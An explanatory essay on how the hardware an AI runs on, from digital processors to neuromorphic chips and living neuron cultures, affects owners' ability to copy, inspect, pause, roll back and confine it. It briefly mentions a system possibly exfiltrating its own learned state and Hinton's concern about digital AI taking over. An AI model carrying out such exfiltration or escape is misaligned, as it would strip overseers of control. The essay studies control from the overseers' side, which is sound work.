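# How the hardware an intelligent system runs on affects how well it can be controlled: digital, neuromorphic and living neural computers

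## What control means, and the kinds of hardware compared

An artificial intelligence system's substrate is the hardware or tissue in which it computes and stores what it has learned. For nearly every system in use, the substrate is an ordinary digital computer. Engineers also build neuromorphic chips, which they model on the nervous system, and one company now sells a computer whose working part is a layer of living human neurons. Companies that develop unusual substrates mostly hope to save electricity. The choice of substrate also affects how far people can control the system, because an owner can do some things with a computer file that nobody can do with a dish of cells.

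Control means the ability of the people responsible for a system to know what it is doing, limit where it runs, stop it and correct it. It comes in degrees, and people can have some of these abilities without the others. A hospital, for example, may be able to switch off a diagnostic program at once but have no way of finding out why it went wrong. Control is also distinct from good behaviour, because a system can behave well for years on hardware that would leave its owners unable to stop or correct it if it began to behave badly.

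### Five properties

The owners mainly need to control the system's learned state, meaning everything inside it that training or experience has changed and that shapes its later behaviour. Five properties determine how well they can control it.

Copyability is how easily and exactly someone can make a second system with the same learned state. A spare copy helps an owner study the system, because the owner can test the copy to destruction or keep it unchanged and compare it with the working version later. But copying also makes a system harder to confine, because it can end up running in thousands of places.

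Speed here means how fast the system acts compared with the people and programs that oversee it. Raw operations per second matter only insofar as they affect this relative speed. If a system takes a thousand steps while its reviewer reads the log of the first, the reviewer can only investigate what happened, because it is too late to intervene.

Inspectability is the extent to which an outsider can record and then understand what happens inside a system. A complete recording is not enough to understand a large network, because the recording is only a very long list of numbers. Interpretability research exists to fill this gap by explaining a network's behaviour in terms of what happens inside it.

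Exfiltration is the unauthorised removal of a system's learned state from the hardware where its owner keeps it. A thief, a careless employee or conceivably the system itself might do it. Exfiltration does not require the state to be copyable, since somebody could carry a living culture out of a laboratory in an incubator.

Pausing a system means halting it with its learned state intact, so that it can later resume from the same point. A checkpoint is a saved copy of that state, and rollback means returning the system to an earlier checkpoint. Cutting the power stops almost any machine, but it is harder to ensure that the learned state survives and that the owner can restore a version from before a problem began.

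### Four kinds of machine

Artificial neural networks consist of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a numerical weight that sets its strength. Unit *i* multiplies the signal *x*ⱼ from each unit *j* by the weight *w*ᵢⱼ of the connection between them, adds up the products to get Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ, and passes the sum through a non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights, which take a different physical form in each kind of hardware.

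On an ordinary digital processor, a weight is a number in memory. A separate chip, usually a graphics processor, fetches it, does the arithmetic and sends the result back, and moving the data takes time and energy. The number is exact and stored at a known address, which is what matters for control.

A digital neuromorphic chip puts memory next to computation. Its units usually communicate by spikes, which are brief pulses. A unit accumulates input until it crosses a threshold, fires once, and otherwise stays silent. Intel's Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth work roughly this way, and both use conventional digital circuits, according to the survey *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). A weight on these chips is therefore still a stored number. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025)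 compares two ways of setting the weights. Engineers may train the network on ordinary computers and load the finished weights onto the chip, in which case they hold the original. Or the chip may change its own weights while it runs, which is called on-chip learning, and the weights then drift away from every copy its owners have. Loihi has circuits for on-chip learning.

In analog chips, a weight is a physical property such as electrical conductance rather than a stored number, as Fischer, Ay and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Silicon*, a survey of networks that compute through the physics of their materials. If a connection has a conductance of 3 microsiemens and the incoming signal is 0.2 volts, then by Ohm's law a current of 0.6 microamperes flows. Where several such wires meet, their currents add to give the weighted sum, without any part of the chip carrying out a multiplication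 in the usual sense. This method loses precision because noise limits how finely anyone can set or read a conductance, and small manufacturing differences (device mismatch) make two nominally identical chips respond differently. Fischer and colleagues note that a network trained in simulation typically needs calibration to the particular chip that will run it.

The label "neuromorphic" covers both chips whose weights are exact numbers and chips whose weights are slightly imprecise physical quantities. For copying or restoring a system, that difference matters more than whether the chip uses spikes.

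The fourth kind of hardware is made of living neurons. Biologists reprogramme adult human cells into stem cells, turn these into neurons, and grow the neurons on an electrode array, which stimulates them and records their activity. Most laboratories grow the neurons in a flat layer, called a neuron culture. Others grow brain organoids, which are small three-dimensional clusters with a structure closer to that of a brain. Names for this technology include "synthetic biological intelligence", "organoid intelligence" and "wetware", and some researchers also call it neuromorphic.

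Neurons spike too, through rapid changes in the voltage across their membranes. A computer turns information into electrical pulses on chosen electrodes, and neurons near those electrodes fire and set off others. The array detects the resulting spikes, and software logs each one as an electrode number and a time. A readout, normally a digital program, turns the log into an answer or a move in a game, and the computer may then send the cells further pulses as feedback. In *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues, 2026), a feedback pulse carried 2.5 microamperes for 160 microseconds. A good part of any living-neuron computer is therefore an ordinary digital computer, which its owners can control in the usual way.

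The tissue, however, needs warmth, nutrients, gas exchange and the removal of waste. It changes as it matures, it is active even when nobody stimulates it, and it dies.

### How large they are today

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not usually publish the number of weights in their leading language models. LFM-7B, a small language model from Liquid AI, has 7 billion weights, according to Science News' *More brainlike computers could change AI for the better*. The largest models that anyone can download have a trillion or more. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

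The same article describes Hala Point, the world's largest neuromorphic system when Intel announced it in 2024. It holds 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and 1.15 billion electronic neurons, about a million per chip, in a box the size of a suitcase. Analog machines have far fewer neurons. BrainScaleS-2, a research chip from Heidelberg University that uses analog circuits to model neurons, has 512 neurons and up to 212,000 connections, and the academic teams behind it have no plans to scale it up.

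The best-known living system on sale is the CL1, from the Melbourne company Cortical Labs. It costs $35,000 to buy or $300 a week to rent over the internet, according to TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells*. Sources disagree on how many neurons it contains. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) gives about 200,000, TechRadar gives 800,000, and the survey by Schottlender and colleagues gives 8 million. The most reliable figure is 800,000, because the survey's own lead author uses it in the later paper on encoding, which reports experiments on the machine. The 8 million looks like a misplaced decimal point. Cultures also vary, so any figure is approximate.

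That later paper reports 64 electrodes, 60 of them usable. The survey gives 59 usable electrodes. According to developers' notes, the number is lower because the hardware reserves five. Either way, there is roughly one usable electrode for every 13,000 neurons.

Cortical Labs advertises a life of up to six months for the cells. This is best read as a maximum, because such cultures currently last a couple of months in general, according to the survey. The usual comparison for organoids is the Neuroplatform from FinalSpark, a Swiss company that also rents out access. Each organoid contains between ten thousand and a million neurons, has eight electrodes, and lasts two to twelve weeks.

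Cortical Labs runs its machines at two sites. It unveiled the Melbourne site in March 2026. Nexithon Technologies reports 120 units there, though this number deserves some caution because the same article's cell count is an outlier. The other site, at the National University of Singapore's medical school, has a rack of 20 units, which NUS Medicine (2026) demonstrated to some 80 guests on 6 August. *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026) gives the company's figure of about 25 watts per unit. The 20 units hold 16 million neurons in total, but each CL1 holds a single culture on a single array, according to *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a team from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe. The rack is therefore 20 separate small networks unless software passes signals between them.

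Renting also complicates the matter of where a system runs. Schottlender and colleagues work in Dresden, and the neurons they trained were in Melbourne.

These counts can't be converted into one another. A weight belongs to one connection, and an electronic neuron is a simple threshold device. Patel and colleagues cite work in which an artificial network needed five to eight hidden layers to imitate the input and output of one human neuron. Comparing Hala Point to an owl's brain, which has about as many neurons, is almost no guide to what Hala Point can do.

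### Holding ability fixed

The CL1, a living neural computer, looks far easier to control than a leading language model. It selects from a handful of responses through about sixty electrodes, and its cells die within months. Neural cultures have learned to steer towards a target in a simulated grid and to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1. Bloomberg Law's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) describes the technology as "years or decades away" from challenging the mainstream.

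Most of that reassurance comes from the systems' limited abilities, though, and has little to do with their being made of tissue. A digital program that could only tell a 0 from a 1 would be just as harmless.

Let *C*(*a*, *s*) be the control people have over a system of ability *a* on substrate *s*. Comparing today's best-known machines means comparing *C*(high, digital) with *C*(low, living), and any gap between the two mixes the effect of ability with the effect of hardware. To isolate the effect of hardware, a comparison has to hold ability fixed and change only the substrate.

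Such pairs already exist at low levels of ability. Mihai Petrovici of the University of Bern trained a spiking network to play the video game Pong on BrainScaleS-2 and compared it with a simulation of the same network on an ordinary processor. Petrovici was interested in energy, and the chip used a thousandth as much, but a study of control also needs one network on two substrates. Zhou and colleagues compared less closely matched systems. They gave living cultures and a deep Q-network, a standard digital program that learns by trial and error, the same navigation task and the same number of moves. With the best stimulation settings, the cultures scored 1.18 and 1.25 times as high as the deep Q-network in the two versions of the task. Those scores are close enough for a study to compare which of the two learners an owner could copy, read or restore.

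No living or analog computer comparable to a language model exists to test, so the comparison at that level has to rest on argument. One useful test is whether each property of the hardware would remain in a more capable system. A digital weight is an exact number in a network of any size, so the consequences of that exactness will remain. The CL1's sixty electrodes are a limit of current engineering, and laboratories already have much denser arrays. Cell death is an intermediate case, because better life support can postpone it but nobody has shown how to prevent it.

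A system's ability may depend partly on its substrate. Fischer and colleagues compared a wide range of physical substrates and found that none was best overall, since each suited different kinds of work. Perhaps no dish of neurons will ever do what a language model does, in which case there is no need to ask how to control one that did. That may well be right, but it would still be a mistake to credit the tissue with safety that comes from the system's limited abilities, because that safety may not last as long as any that comes from the tissue itself. Someone who assesses a CL1 today can fairly count its weakness in its favour, but should list it separately, because the next model may be more capable.

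## Find where the learned behaviour is stored

Before an owner can copy, inspect or roll back a system, somebody has to work out which parts hold its learned state. That state is often stored in several places. Some machines that contain living neurons even keep all of their trained skill in an ordinary digital program.

Learned behaviour is easiest to locate in a language model that works as an agent, carrying out tasks in many steps. Training produced its weight file, which normally stays the same while the agent works. The agent also has a working memory, or context, which is the text the model reads before each step: its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its earlier actions. Many agents can also write notes to a file or database and look them up days later. Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, point out that a large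 model can adapt to examples in its context without changing its weights.

Suppose a manager tells an agent that refunds above $500 need approval. The rule is now in the agent's context, and clearing the context removes it. But if the agent copied the rule into its notes, the rule returns the next time the agent reads them. Restoring last month's weights while leaving the notes in place therefore doesn't restore last month's agent. The context, notes and weights are all digital data, though, so an owner who knows where to look can read and delete them.

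### Neuromorphic and analog chips

A digital neuromorphic chip keeps its weights in blocks of memory called synapse tables. When on-chip learning is off, the tables match the file that engineers loaded. Finding the learned behaviour is harder when the chip learns while it runs, as in the system Hajizada and colleagues built on Intel's Loihi 2, which learns to recognise objects from video.

An ordinary graphics processor turns each video frame into 1,280 numbers, using a ready-made image network whose weights never change. The chip compares those numbers with its prototypes, each of which consists of the 1,280 input weights of a single neuron. Each category of object has one or more prototypes. The neuron with the closest match fires first, and its spike silences the others. The chip then sends that neuron's number to the host computer, where a small program looks up its category, such as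 "laptop".

The skill is thus spread over the graphics processor, the chip and the host. The chip holds most of what the system learned while operating, and needs only 384 kilobytes to store up to 300 prototypes at one byte per weight. But if the host lost its lookup table, the chip would still output which neuron had won, and nobody would know what that neuron stood for until someone showed the system labelled objects again.

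Whether a prototype changes after the chip has first stored it depends on the version of the learning rule. In the full version, the winning neuron's weights *w* change after every frame:

*w* ← *w* + *α*(*r x* − |*r*| *y w*)

Here *x* is the input, *y* is the dot product of *w* and *x*, which measures how well they match, *r* is +1 after a correct answer and −1 after a wrong one, and *α* is that neuron's own learning rate. Suppose a prototype has two weights, (1, 0), the input is (0.6, 0.8) and the learning rate is 0.1. The match *y* is then 0.6. A correct answer moves the prototype to (1, 0.08), slightly towards the input. A wrong answer moves it to (0.88, −0.08), which is shorter and turned away from the input, so the neuron will respond more weakly next time. The learning rate falls as a neuron builds up a record of correct answers, so it is also part of the learned state, and a copy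 of the weights alone would not include it.

The rule has this form so that each connection can apply it using only local values. An earlier version of the algorithm rescaled the whole prototype after every update. On Loihi 2, a few small processors would have to do this rescaling, interrupting the network to read and rewrite all 1,280 weights. An owner who wanted to monitor every weight while the chip was learning would probably have the same problem.

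So far the full version runs only in simulation, because of limits in the chip's current software. On the physical chip, learning only adds new prototypes. When no prototype is close enough to a new frame, or the closest one gives the wrong answer, the chip copies the frame's 1,280 numbers into the weights of an unused neuron and never changes them again. This takes about twice as many prototypes as the full version, but the chip still reached 90% accuracy across 40 categories after 25 video clips of each. It also makes the learned state unusually easy to audit, because comparing the chip's memory on two dates would show new prototypes but no altered ones. "On-chip learning" can therefore mean very different things, so an owner should ask which weights can change and how often.

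An analog chip holds its weights in the physical state of its components, not in a table of exact numbers. Some of these chips use memristors, which store a weight as a resistance. Patel and colleagues explain that memristors and networks of silver nanowires can adjust their conductance in response to the voltages and currents around them, so the same device both holds a weight and changes it.

Even a perfect list of conductances would be incomplete, because it would leave out the device mismatch. The mismatch comes from manufacturing, not learning, but training on the chip adapts to it. If one connection passes 5% more current than its setting should give, training will tend to settle on a slightly lower setting. That setting is wrong for the same connection on another chip, which is one reason weights moved between analog chips can fail to work. The learned state of an analog chip is best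 thought of as its conductances together with the particular hardware they fit, plus any calibration values on the computer that controls it.

### Tissue with a trained readout

In living tissue, experience can change the strength of synapses (the junctions between neurons), the wiring, and how readily each neuron fires. Some of these changes fade in seconds and others last. How much an owner has to worry about them depends on the design, and laboratories use two very different ones. In reservoir computing, the tissue only transforms signals, and a digital readout does the learning. In closed-loop learning, the system sends feedback on the tissue's performance back to the tissue, which itself changes.

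The review *Neuromorphic Devices and Computing for Sensing, Memory, and Control* describes a reservoir as a network with fixed weights and a trained readout. The tissue is useful because it mixes its inputs in complicated, non-linear ways, which can make patterns easier for a simple program to tell apart. If an array records spike counts *c*₁ to *c*₈, a linear readout gives each possible answer a score of *v*₁*c*₁ + … + *v*₈*c*₈ and picks the answer with the highest score. Training sets each answer's values of *v*, which are stored as ordinary numbers in a file.

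Brainoware, which Cai and colleagues built in 2023, is the best-known example of a brain organoid used as a reservoir, a component that normally stays fixed while only the readout is trained. It sent speech to a human brain organoid as electrical pulses and used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, as the readout to decode the organoid's response, according to *Advanced Brain-on-a-Chip for Wetware Computing*. Accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% after training. However, the review *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* also reports changes in the organoid's functional connectivity, the pattern of which areas tend to be active together. The tissue may therefore have changed despite being called a reservoir, and some of the gain may have come from that change. Researchers could test this by fitting one new readout to responses from before training and another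 to responses from afterwards, since any difference between their scores would have to come from the tissue.

*Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* (Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier, 2026) comes closer to the pure design. A robot arm slid a touch sensor across each of the 26 Braille letters ten times at each of five depths, producing 1,300 recordings. Each of eight regions on the sensor's surface was matched to one electrode under an organoid on FinalSpark's Neuroplatform. Software converted the activity in each region into the number, strength, length and delay of the pulses on its electrode. The software then counted the organoid's spikes at each electrode for half a second, and a support vector machine, a common type of digital classifier, learned to identify the letter from the eight counts.

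Classification using one organoid averaged about 61% accuracy, where guessing would give under 4%. Using three organoids together, with 24 counts, gave 83%. But Liu and colleagues also trained the same kind of classifier directly on the stimulation pattern, without an organoid, and it reached 82%. The pulses already contained the information that distinguishes the letters. The organoids preserved that information, and the experiment did not require them to learn. The researchers describe it as a study of encoding and decoding rather than a test of organoid learning.

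They do argue that the organoids made the system more robust. When they corrupted half the channels with random noise, the three-organoid system kept 83% accuracy, while the direct classifier fell to 55%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they added the noise to the spike counts after the organoids had responded, so the organoids can't have filtered it out. The three-organoid system more likely stayed accurate because its three sets of counts contain a lot of overlapping information.

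The Braille system's trained skill is stored in its classifier, a small digital file fitted to those three organoids. If one died, its replacement would respond differently, so the classifier would need retraining. Replaying all 1,300 recordings to a new organoid at one per second would take about 22 minutes.

### Tissue that learns

*From microelectrode arrays to all-optical and multimodal neural interfaces* explains that in closed-loop designs, feedback tied to performance can change the synaptic connections themselves. The DishBrain experiment made this approach famous. In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) connected cultures of human or mouse neurons to the video game Pong. (By "sentience" they mean responsiveness to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes.) Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position, and activity in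 other regions moved the paddle up or down. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same brief, predictable burst, while a miss led to four seconds of unpredictable stimulation. The design was based on the free energy principle, which implies that neurons will change their activity in ways that avoid unpredictable input.

Kagan and colleagues ran 399 sessions and compared the first five minutes of play with the last fifteen. The sessions included controls that used nutrient medium without cells, cultures that received no information about the ball, or simulated random activity. Rallies grew longer only when living cultures played with feedback. The human cultures began worse than the cell-free dishes, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. By the end, though, both the human and the mouse cultures beat every control.

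Improvement at a game is not enough to show that neurons learned it. *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, a December 2024 preprint by Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues, cites work in which even an inanimate hydrogel, which has no synapses, got better at Pong. DishBrain's cell-free dishes did not improve, which supports the claim that its neurons learned, but this control covered only one inert material.

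Robbins and colleagues gave mouse organoids the task of balancing a pole on a virtual cart. In each organoid, they chose two sites to receive the pole's angle and two whose firing pushed the cart left or right. Another 5 to 12 sites could receive training pulses. When the pole fell, and the average of the last five attempts was worse than that of the last twenty, a digital program called the coach picked a pair of training sites to stimulate. The coach also learned, by keeping an estimated value for each pair and raising it when performance improved after that pair's pulses.

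The study used 16 organoids. In experiments that alternated between kinds of training, the organoids reached the threshold for skilled control in 22.8% of 15-minute cycles with the coach, 4.4% with random training pulses and 2.3% with no training. Coaching in every cycle raised the rate to 45.4%. UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) gives the headline comparison from the final paper, published in Cell Reports, as 46% against 4.5%. This seems to compare continuous coaching with random pulses from the alternating experiments, so the preprint's 22.8% against 4.4% is the fairer comparison. It is still imperfect, because the random patterns used five sites and the coach's used two.

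After 45 minutes of rest, performance was back at its starting level, according to UC Santa Cruz. The coach's estimates can last as long as somebody keeps the file, and the preprint tracks them through whole experiments. After a rest, most of what the system retains from its training may therefore be digital, in the coach's estimates and the list of sites that the researchers chose. But the file is not a recipe, because the same pulses helped at some times and did harm at others, depending on the state of the tissue.

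### A living system, part by part

Zhou and colleagues, whose navigation task the previous section used as a comparison, offer the clearest account of where learning happens in a closed-loop system. They describe the whole machine with one equation:

*y*ₜ = *d*(*b*(*e*(*x*ₜ)))

At step *t*, the encoder *e* turns a sensor reading *x*ₜ into electrical pulses, the biological part *b* responds with spikes, and the decoder *d* turns the spikes into an action *y*ₜ.

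In the experiment, a simulated agent searched for food on a six-by-six grid by following an odour. The sensor read −1 if the odour was strongest to the left, 0 if it was strongest ahead, and +1 if it was strongest to the right or behind. The encoder converted these readings linearly into a pulse rate between a minimum and a maximum, so limits of 4 and 60 pulses per second gave rates of 4, 32 and 60. In the final layout, a group of electrodes in the middle of the array pulsed together at that rate. The decoder counted spikes in three outer regions, one each for turning left, moving forward and turning right, and chose the action whose region had risen most above its normal level of activity.

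Engineers can print every number in *e* and *d*, but nobody can read the biological parameters, which Zhou and colleagues call *θ*_b, or set them to a chosen value. The symbol covers synapses, wiring and every other biological process that affects how the culture responds, without modelling any of them. These parameters change from step to step, through feedback or the culture's own activity, and the model explicitly allows them to change without outside input. A digital network's weights stay the same when it is left alone, but *θ*_b may not.

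The layout makes it possible to tell which part learned. Every central electrode delivers the same signal, so nothing in the encoder connects "food on the left" with the left-hand region. The decoder only counts activity, so if the agent gets better at choosing the correct action, something between the encoder and decoder has changed. The only complication is that the decoder was not perfectly constant, because the software remeasured each region's normal activity before every episode.

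Most of the effort went into finding settings for the encoder. Zhou and colleagues varied six properties of the stimulation, such as its strength and maximum rate, which gave 1,296 combinations. They tested these on 26 cultures over about 4,000 hours of play. A first round of short trials cut the list to 64 combinations, and a second round left 12 that consistently beat the controls. The settings also produced learning in cultures that had not been used to select them. Much of the work behind this living system's success therefore produced a short list of numbers that anybody could copy, although a new culture would still have to learn the task.

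The cultures modestly outperformed the deep Q-network both in a single run of 150 steps and in five 30-step episodes separated by rests. They did 3.6 times as well as replayed recordings of spontaneous activity in the single run, and 5.6 times as well in the episodes.

Two controls test whether the cultures had learned. Zhou and colleagues measured how often the chosen action matched the correct one, which would happen 33% of the time by chance. For the top 1% of configurations, the rate rose from 39% in the first episode to 53% in the fifth. When the team ran the same recordings through a decoder with the regions shuffled, the average rate fell to about chance and stayed there. When they replaced the culture with cell-free medium, the rate stayed at about 10% or below. That is much worse than chance, so the medium's score is a poor estimate of an untrained culture's, but it shows that the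 electronics could not do the task alone.

One of the shuffled decoders swapped left and right but kept "forward" unchanged, and about two-thirds of the improvement remained. This suggests that the cultures mostly learned when to move forward.

These results support learning in the tissue, with some reservations. The best 1% of many trials will look impressive partly by luck, and the improvement was about half as large in the top 10%. Nearly all of the gain in the top group came in the last episode. Earlier trials may also have affected later ones, since the rests between trials were as short as those between episodes.

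The comparison with the deep Q-network is weak evidence about ability. Both learners had 150 interactions, and deep Q-networks usually need many more. This one had a single layer of eight units and learned from each experience only once. It needed at least four times as many episodes to equal the cultures, but a computer can run extra episodes very quickly, while a culture takes seconds over each step. Given up to 1,000 episodes, the network reached about 75% of the maximum possible score. The cultures were still improving when the experiment ended, so their limit is unknown. The task is also easy enough to solve with a simple handwritten rule, which is to turn towards the odour and go forward when it is straight ahead. Comparing the learners after equal numbers of interactions measures how fast they learn from very little experience. The longer run is more relevant to judging how hard a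 system will be to control, because that depends on how capable it can become.

### Replace one part and test again

An owner can find where any of these machines stores a learned skill by replacing or resetting one part, leaving the rest alone, and checking whether the skill survives. If it does, that part was not the only place that stored it. If the skill disappears, the machine needed that part, but the part may not have stored the skill, since unplugging the power supply would have the same effect. The best replacement is therefore an untrained part of the same kind, such as a fresh culture or the weight file from before training.

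Liu and colleagues' direct classifier is a version of this test. They removed the organoids and trained a new classifier, and accuracy hardly changed, so the skill did not depend on anything the tissue had learned. The cell-free medium in Zhou and colleagues' experiment shows that the cells were necessary, but not that they stored the skill. A stronger test would be to replace the trained culture with an untrained one after the fifth episode. If the score fell back to its first-episode level, the trained culture must have stored what the system had learned.

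A tester can measure too late or too early. Loihi 2 can store a new prototype from a single frame, and Kagan and colleagues saw apparent learning within five minutes, so a slow test may measure relearning instead of the original skill. With the pole-balancing organoids, the risk is testing too early. Their coach does nothing while the pole is up, so wiping its estimates in the middle of an attempt would make no difference. To find out whether the estimates matter, a tester would have to let the organoid rest for 45 minutes and then compare how fast it improves with the old coach and with a blank one.

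Sometimes two parts of a system store the same behaviour. An agent may have a rule in both its context and its notes, for example, and will keep following it if someone clears only one of them. The tester should therefore clear each part separately and then both together. This is quick on digital hardware, because the owner can restore everything afterwards. Nobody can return a trained tissue culture to its untrained state, so the tester has to compare it with an untrained culture, which will differ in more than its training. The tester needs several untrained cultures to measure how much they vary among themselves. With only one, a lower score might just mean that the new culture was a poor one.

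## Test whether the learned state can be copied

A tester who swaps parts in and out of a machine would like a spare copy of the trained system to work on. Making one requires reading the learned state out of the first machine, then putting it into a second in a form that produces the same behaviour. Both steps are trivial on a digital computer, where the learned state is a file. With analog chips, the second step is usually the difficult one, and nobody can yet do either step with living tissue.

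### Hinton's argument

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton thinks that copying gives digital AI a large advantage over brains. In the abstract of his 2023 talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he says that engineers make the chips in ordinary computers precisely, and spend a lot of energy running them, so that exactly the same model can run on physically different machines. Hinton calls such a model immortal because it survives the loss of any computer, or even every computer, as long as someone has stored the weights.

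Digital copies of a model don't always behave exactly the same. Processors round each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and different processors split up the additions differently. Occasionally, this makes a language model choose a different word. The weights are still identical, though, and programmers can keep the order of the additions the same if they accept some loss of speed.

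Exact copies can also pool what they learn. Suppose a developer starts *K* copies with the same weights *w* and gives each one different data. Copy *k* works out a change Δ*w*ₖ that would improve its own performance, and every copy then applies the average of all the changes:

*w* ← *w* + (Δ*w*₁ + … + Δ*w*_K)/*K*

If a weight is 0.50 and two copies of a model calculate changes of +0.04 and −0.01, both apply the average and move to 0.515, so each now reflects data that it never processed. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. In a June 2025 talk summarised on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, he said they are millions of times better than people at sharing information.

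Averaging works only if each weight has the same function in every copy. Two networks that started training from different random weights don't meet that condition, even if both are digital. Neuron 7 in one may do what neuron 12 does in the other, so averaging the two networks usually produces one that performs worse than either.

Somebody also has to run the pooling. The copies of a language model that answer the public normally have fixed weights. Unless they can read the same notes, one copy learns nothing from another's conversations until the developer trains a new version, and the developer can check the data first. Without shared notes, these copies don't fit Hinton's description in *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, a 2023 interview in The Spectator: "When one agent learns something, all the others know it instantly."

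If engineers gave up exact copies, they could use very low-power analog parts and have each machine learn to exploit the particular behavior of its own parts. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) attributes the power savings to using the physics of the hardware to compute directly, without digital emulation. But a network that has learned to work around device mismatch fits only the hardware it learned on. In a 2022 paper quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024), Hinton wrote that the resulting weights "are only useful for that specific hardware instance". He calls this kind of computation mortal because what the network has learned is lost when its hardware fails.

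Hinton spent part of his last years at Google trying to build a system whose chips would learn by varying their conductances. Each chip would have had to learn separately, or "go to school", as he put it in a 2023 New Yorker profile that Nieman Storyboard republished with annotations. In exchange, he thought power use might fall from a megawatt to thirty watts.

In the same profile, Hinton says he is concerned about digital intelligence taking over because it is immortal and easy to replicate. If he is right, an analog AI that nobody could copy ought to be less dangerous. Part of that safety would come from the analog machine knowing less, since digital systems become more capable by pooling what they learn. That part disappears when the systems being compared are equally capable. The rest comes from the analog system being unable to multiply or outlive its hardware. How much safety this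 adds depends on how firmly the hardware prevents copying.

### Moving weights from chip to chip

*Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* defines a computation as mortal if it is not immortal, which makes every computation one or the other. Experiments with chips show that mortality is instead a matter of degree.

Jin and Chaffey (2026) designed an analog circuit that can learn on its own hardware and tested it in simulations that model individual transistors (*The Reciprocal τ-Cell*). Their network has 13 cells and 42 two-way connections, and its task is to identify the species of an iris from four measurements of the flower. To test copying, they trained the network in ordinary software and loaded the weights into simulated circuits with varying amounts of device mismatch. The mismatch was random error in the transistors' threshold voltages, roughly the voltages at which they switch on.

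Errors of a few thousandths of a volt matter because these transistors work in a range where current rises exponentially with voltage:

*I* ∝ exp(*V*/*nU*_T)

At room temperature *nU*_T is about 39 millivolts, so a 1.3-millivolt error changes a transistor's current by about 3%, and a 5-millivolt error changes it by about 14%.

Jin and Chaffey expect about 1.3 millivolts of mismatch for transistors of the size they simulated. At that level, the copied weights identified 93.3% of the test flowers correctly. The median fell to 86.7% at 3 millivolts and 76.7% at 5, and the worst circuit scored 53%. The higher levels represent smaller transistors, which are harder to make alike. So the circuit as designed tolerates copying, and the serious failures would occur in a denser version. The test set had only 30 flowers, so each one counts for 3.3 percentage points, but that is too little to explain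 a fall to 16 correct.

Jin and Chaffey then took the four worst circuits and let each continue learning on its own hardware, starting from the copied weights. Their accuracy rose from 53–63% to 88–96%. Part of the original failure came from the output cells, which amplified the scores for the three species by different amounts on each chip. One correction factor per output might have recovered some of the lost accuracy without retraining. The comparison also lacks a mismatched circuit that learned from scratch, so it is hard to tell how much the copied weights contributed to the recovery.

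Software has no quirks of its own, so this was an easier transfer than the one Hinton has in mind, from one analog chip to another. A simple calculation gives an idea of the difference. Suppose a connection on chip A passes (1 + *a*) times the current that its setting implies, and the same connection on chip B passes (1 + *b*) times. If training on A arrives at an effective weight of *w*, the setting must be *w*/(1 + *a*). On chip B that setting produces

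*w*(1 + *b*)/(1 + *a*) ≈ *w*(1 + *b* − *a*)

The copy now has the errors of both chips. If *a* and *b* are independent and of similar size, the combined error is typically √2, or about 1.4, times that of a copy from software. Retraining could probably still repair it. The calculation assumes that training corrects each connection separately, though, and a network that came to rely on several quirks acting together could lose far more when copied.

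Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex produced a circuit of that kind and described it in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996). He used a field-programmable gate array, a digital chip whose wiring the user sets with a configuration file, to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone. A program generated random configurations for a block of ten by ten cells, tested each on the real chip, and bred new ones from the best over thousands of generations. Thompson left out the clock, the regular pulse that keeps a digital circuit in step, so the evolved circuits could use the chip's analog behaviour.

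The winning circuit relied heavily on the chip's physical properties. Some cells had no path of connections to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value. They presumably influenced their neighbours through the power supply or stray electrical coupling. When he loaded the same configuration into a different block of the same chip, performance dropped, and it took about a hundred more generations to restore it. The circuit's behaviour didn't fully transfer, even though every bit of the configuration was copied correctly and the chip is normally classed as digital.

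Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025), in *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*, report nearly the opposite case, an analog chip whose small neural network was trained entirely in software. The network recognises which of four directions an arrow points in, using black-and-white images of eight by eight pixels. The team built the trained weights into the chip as capacitors of fixed sizes, so every chip the factory makes is a copy. They ran 4,078 images through five of the chips, ten times each. The software scored 98.65%, and the chips' average accuracy differed from that by 0.84% to 2.18%.

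These copies are good partly because each neuron outputs only a 1 or a 0, so a small voltage error doesn't change the output unless it pushes the neuron across its threshold. For 90.3% of the images, every chip gave the same answer as the software in every run. The remaining images mostly depended on neurons whose positive and negative inputs nearly cancelled. Testing one chip is therefore enough to predict the accuracy of the others quite well, but not their answers to the borderline cases.

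Training can also make a learned state easier to copy. In *Towards transferable lightweight neuromorphic computing through a model-free temporal-switch framework*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a memristor reservoir and a trained digital readout to recognise ten spoken digits. A readout trained on one set of three memristors scored 28.2% when moved to another set. Readouts trained on two other sets scored 67.8% and 81.8% on the same target set. A single readout trained on responses from all three source sets scored 92.4% on the target set without any adjustment.

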